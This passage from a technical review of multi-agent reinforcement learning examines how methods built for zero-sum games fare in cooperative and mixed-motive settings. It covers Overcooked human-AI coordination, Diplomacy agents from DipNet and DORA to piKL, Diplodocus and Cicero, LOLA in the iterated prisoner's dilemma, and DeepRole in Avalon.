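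Anyone making such a count would also have to decide what each paper studied, which the name of the game may not reveal. AlphaStar played StarCraft as a zero-sum game, while researchers who use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge study a team playing against a fixed program. For their comparison, Papoudakis and colleagues made two competitive tasks cooperative by freezing the opponent's policy. A keyword count could easily misclassify all of this work.

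### Common interest without bargaining

The literature on teams is much weaker evidence that researchers studied mixed motives. Agents that all receive the same reward, like Dota 2 heroes with full team spirit, have nothing to bargain over. One message would solve the climbing game, for example. If Ann tells Bob that she will play high, he has good reason to believe her, since she would lose 30 by lying. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect has no such reason to believe the other's promise to deny.

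Centralised training also leaves out the problem of playing with a partner who has different conventions, which cross-play exposed in Hanabi. Hu, Hady and colleagues say these methods usually assume a fixed set of agents and often struggle when the team changes.

Researchers in this field could fairly reply that Dafoe and colleagues' concerns about trust and commitment cover only part of cooperation. The tiling proof shows that teammates with identical goals can face one of the hardest planning problems in computer science. Such teams are common outside the laboratory, since one owner often controls many machines. Bernstein and colleagues gave two robots pushing a box as an everyday example of a hard team problem. Twenty-five years later, Park and colleagues tested a simulated version in which two agents are rewarded only when they have pushed the same box to a wall. QMIX and three methods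 designed to improve exploration all failed. Park and colleagues' own method succeeded by also rewarding the agents for jointly moving things that rarely move. Researchers therefore could not have solved credit assignment and coordination quickly before turning to mixed motives.

The history of these methods also complicates the claim that zero-sum games shaped how researchers approached cooperation. Independent Q-learning, value decomposition and multi-agent PPO all adapt single-agent methods, and none of them uses a minimax value. Their weaknesses also come from their single-agent origins. In the climbing game, an independent learner gives up on the best action because it treats its partner as part of the environment. A minimax learner would also give up on that action, but because it assumes its partner is an opponent.

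## What happened when zero-sum methods met other games

Self-play, search and regret minimisation were built for contests, and the most direct test of them is a game where an agent needs partners. Pluribus had already used regret minimisation in a six-player game, but it was a form of poker that gave players little scope to cooperate.

### Overcooked

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, with five kitchens that pose different problems. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so this is a common-interest game.

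| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must agree on which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round |

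Some agents trained by self-play and others in a small population of learning agents. A third kind trained with a model that imitated people. Carroll and colleagues built this model from half of their recorded games, about 16 per kitchen, and used the other half to build a second imitation model that stood in for a human partner in tests.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to match a program that simply imitated people. The agents that had trained with a human model did much better. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model outscored both alternatives in three kitchens and did about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Their overall lead was statistically significant, but Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games,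 many of them because the person mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games restored, the lead over plain self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues attribute the failure to what happens when the other player makes a mistake. In a contest, an agent that plans for the worst reply and expects 3 points may get 7 if its opponent chooses badly. But in a cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner and expects 8 points may get 1 if its partner chooses badly. Self-play gives an agent no practice with such mistakes, or with habits that differ from its own. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with their human partners until the humans gave way.

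Practice with a varied set of partners might have helped as much as practice with a human model. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because training in a population had not solved the problem, but their population had only three agents. Later researchers tried much larger populations. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with partners from many self-play runs, including early versions that play badly. Like Other-Play in Hanabi, this method uses no human data.

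*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models with real players in three of the kitchens and found that the models did not cover the range of ways people divided the cooking and deliveries, so tests with people are still necessary even when such stand-ins are available. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people each play with six different agents in random order. This design separates differences between agents from differences between people better than Carroll and colleagues' did.

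### Poker methods in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. If England supports a French move into Belgium but France moves into Holland, the support is wasted. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

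Researchers usually score a drawn game of Diplomacy by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of the squares. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score about 59, 33 and 8 per cent. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, so an average player among the seven scores 14.3 per cent. The fixed total makes Diplomacy technically a zero-sum game, but with seven players, two can gain together at the others' expense.

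In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate how people played in more than 150,000 games. Further training by self-play made it play better in games with other self-play programs but worse in games with programs that imitated people.

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues then added regret matching, the rule behind the champion poker programs. Their program, SearchBot, uses it to choose its orders.

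1. A network trained on 46,148 human games proposes likely orders for every player.
2. The program simulates what would follow from combinations of these orders, assuming that everybody will play like the human games from the next turn on. After two or three turns of movement, a second network estimates the final scores.
3. Regret matching uses those estimates to approximate an equilibrium for the current turn, and SearchBot plays its part.

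In Diplomacy, which has seven players, regret matching is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. SearchBot, which used it, still scored 26.6 per cent over 116 anonymous games on a popular website and ranked 17th of 901 players. Regret matching had already won at poker, and it could evidently work in a game of shifting alliances too, at least when the candidate moves and the predictions of what would follow came from human games.

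### Learning Diplomacy without people

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human games. DORA starts from random play and learns with an algorithm derived from Nash-Q. At each position it uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium for one turn, then trains its networks to predict the resulting moves and values. Since a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions, DORA also makes small changes to promising actions and keeps the changes that would improve them.

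In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players. It scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. It was still highly exploitable, and a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90 per cent of games. Go programs have also combined superhuman play with exploitable strategies.

In the seven-player game, an agent's results depended on which other agents were playing. Each entry in the table is the score of one agent among six copies of another. The last agent started with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but kept proposing human-like moves during training.

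| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Six copies of DORA almost shut out any other agent that joined them, but a single DORA among six SearchBots scored below average. Skill alone cannot easily explain both results. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had learned an equilibrium very different from human play. DORA also did poorly among six copies from a separate training run, scoring 7.5 per cent, and 3.2 per cent when the runs swapped places. This resembles the collapse of Hanabi agents in cross-play.

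DORA scored above average against six DipNets, so it could do well against weaker programs that played like people. But SearchBot, which used a similar search with human-trained networks, scored more than twice as high.

### Search held close to human play

A program that only imitates people makes their mistakes, while one that only seeks the best score may stop behaving in ways they expect. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two aims in a method called piKL. Let $\tau_i$ be player $i$'s anchor policy, which imitates people, and $\pi_i$ the policy that the search is looking for. Each player maximises

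$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)} .$$

The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the other players' policies stay fixed and $Q(a)$ is the expected score from action $a$, the best policy is

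$$\pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose a familiar order 80 per cent of the time and an unusual one 20 per cent of the time. The familiar order is worth 20 per cent of the final score and the unusual one 25 per cent. The program chooses the unusual order about 29 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 97 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. If people never choose an action, its anchor probability is zero, so the program never chooses it either, however good it looks.

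In Diplomacy, the other players' policies are not fixed, so piKL repeats the calculation for every player until their average policies converge. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six imitation agents. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored slightly higher than search without the penalty and predicted human orders better.

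Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the same idea during self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws a new $\lambda$ for each of them at every step of the search. It then chooses its own move with a very small $\lambda$, which lets it play better than the human-like players it models.

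Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. The table also gives scores from games among programs. All the agents listed for those games had the same network design. BRBot learns the best reply to a program that imitates people. DNVI learns like DORA but starts from human-trained networks.

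| Agent | Role of human play in training | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout, weaker for some player types | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Fixed opponents | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not tested | not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

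The ranks are based on the Elo ratings of the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games. The standard errors in the human games were 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

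DORA scored 13 per cent when playing among people, which is close to average, but the same program had beaten top players at the two-player version.

### Cicero

Meta's program Cicero played ordinary Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private between turns and can break any promise they make. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how Cicero combined anchored search with a language model trained on almost 13 million messages from human games.

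1. Cicero predicts what each player will do by running piKL with an anchor that takes account of the conversation as well as the board.
2. It chooses its own orders, along with orders for its conversation partner that would benefit Cicero and that the partner might plausibly accept.
3. The language model writes a message that fits these planned orders.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would give away something useful to an enemy.

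In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and keeps its armies on the coast. The anchor reflects what people usually do after such a conversation, and the search checks whether England would gain by breaking its promise. Cicero does not try to detect lies separately.

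Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored an average of 25.8 per cent and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it came second. Its score was above the 14.3 per cent that an equal split among the seven players would give. Bakhtin and colleagues compare it with its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent, which it more than doubled. That comparison is less informative because the scores in each game add up to 100, so Cicero's own score determines its opponents' average.

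Cicero's games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have hidden mistakes that longer conversations would reveal. Its opponents also did not know they were playing with a program. Cicero planned its messages around the current turn, without considering how they might affect its relationships later in the game. It therefore showed that a program could negotiate useful joint moves, but not that it could build a reputation for keeping promises.

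### Learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Conventions are not the only difficulty outside zero-sum games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each suspect could give the other a reason to deny the crime by rewarding denial in later rounds, but learners that ignore each other's learning fail to discover this.

Suppose Ann denies with probability $a$ after Bob has denied and always confesses after he has confessed, while Bob denies with probability $b$ in every round. With the payoffs used earlier, a player loses one year by denying and gains three when the other denies. In the long run, their average payoffs per round are

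$$V_{\text{Ann}} = -3 + 3b - ab, \qquad V_{\text{Bob}} = -3 + 3ab - b .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both one half, Ann can raise her immediate payoff by lowering $a$, because denying reduces it and she treats Bob's behaviour as fixed. Once $a$ falls below one third, Bob gains by lowering $b$. Independent learners therefore end up confessing, although Bob would have learned to deny if Ann had kept rewarding him.

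In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed that a learner should anticipate the other's next learning step. Their method, LOLA, replaces the ordinary objective $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ with

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two policies and $\eta$ is the size of the other player's step. The step depends on $\theta_1$, so the learner takes into account how its own policy will change the other's.

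In the example, Bob's next step is $\eta(3a-1)$. Ann therefore considers

$$-3 + (3-a)\,[\,b+\eta(3a-1)\,].$$

At $a=b=\tfrac12$, this changes at a rate of $-\tfrac12+7\eta$ as $a$ rises. An ordinary learner, for whom $\eta$ is zero, lowers $a$. If Bob's steps are larger than $\tfrac1{14}$, Ann raises $a$ instead, because she will gain more from Bob's extra denials than she loses by rewarding them.

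Foerster and colleagues found that in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners with exact knowledge of the payoffs learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, while independent learners defected. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a round-robin tournament of learning algorithms at this game. When agents had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, they still learned to cooperate, though less reliably. LOLA also learned the equilibrium of repeated matching pennies, so a method that can produce cooperation can also work in a zero-sum game.

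LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. Foerster and colleagues also left open how badly an adversary could exploit a LOLA learner. Several later methods, including those that *LOQA* (2024) reviews, are meant to correct the assumption. A minimax player in two-player poker does not face this difficulty.

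### Hidden partners in Avalon

Regret minimisation also succeeded in The Resistance: Avalon, a game where players have partners but may not know who they are. A minority of players are secretly spies, who know one another. Most of the others must work out whom to trust from votes and the results of missions, which spies can sabotage.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) introduced DeepRole, which adds deduction to counterfactual regret minimisation. When two of five players are spies, there are ten possible pairs. If two players go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them is a spy, which rules out three pairs. DeepRole combines such deductions with the strategies it has computed, and uses a neural network to estimate each side's chance of winning so that it doesn't have to search to the end of the game. It surpassed earlier programs and human players in tests.

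DeepRole's success is good evidence that regret methods can handle uncertainty about partners. But Avalon is still a contest between two sides, and the members of each side share a goal. Players have to identify their allies, but they don't have to give them a reason to cooperate, which is the problem in the prisoner's dilemma. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) converts versions of Avalon with up to six players into two-player zero-sum games and solves several exactly, partly with a no-regret algorithm.

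### Failed methods or missing partners?

The Diplomacy results can support two opposite conclusions. DORA's results suggest that methods developed for zero-sum games fail in other games because they don't account for partners and conventions. Those of SearchBot and Diplodocus suggest that the same methods work well once they are anchored to human behaviour.

The second conclusion fits the comparisons better, because regret-based search appears in both the failures and the successes. Jacob and colleagues ran a test that drew the seven players for each game from a pool of eight programs. Imitation alone scored 7.9 per cent. Adding regret matching to human-trained networks raised this to 31.3 per cent, and piKL's explicit penalty raised it to 32.9. The last two figures each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so most of the clear improvement came from search. The penalty mattered more during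 long self-play training. In games among programs, DNVI, which only started from human play, scored about half as much as Diplodocus, which stayed close to human play.

The argument that a program needs no human data did not carry over. For Diplomacy, researchers needed tens of thousands of human games to make their search compatible with people. Overcooked required far fewer recordings, but there may be no recordings of a new kind of partnership.

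Anchoring also helps less in a social dilemma than in a choice between conventions. Suppose people deny half the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and a program uses piKL with $\lambda = 1$. Confessing saves it a year whatever the other suspect does, so the program denies only about 27 per cent of the time, and less as $\lambda$ falls. The anchor preserves some human cooperation, but the search still favours confession. Better search alone would not fix the weaknesses that Melting Pot exposed either, because it would not give agents a reason to reciprocate. A program for such games has to consider how its choices affect what others do later, as LOLA does, or pursue a goal other than its own payoff.
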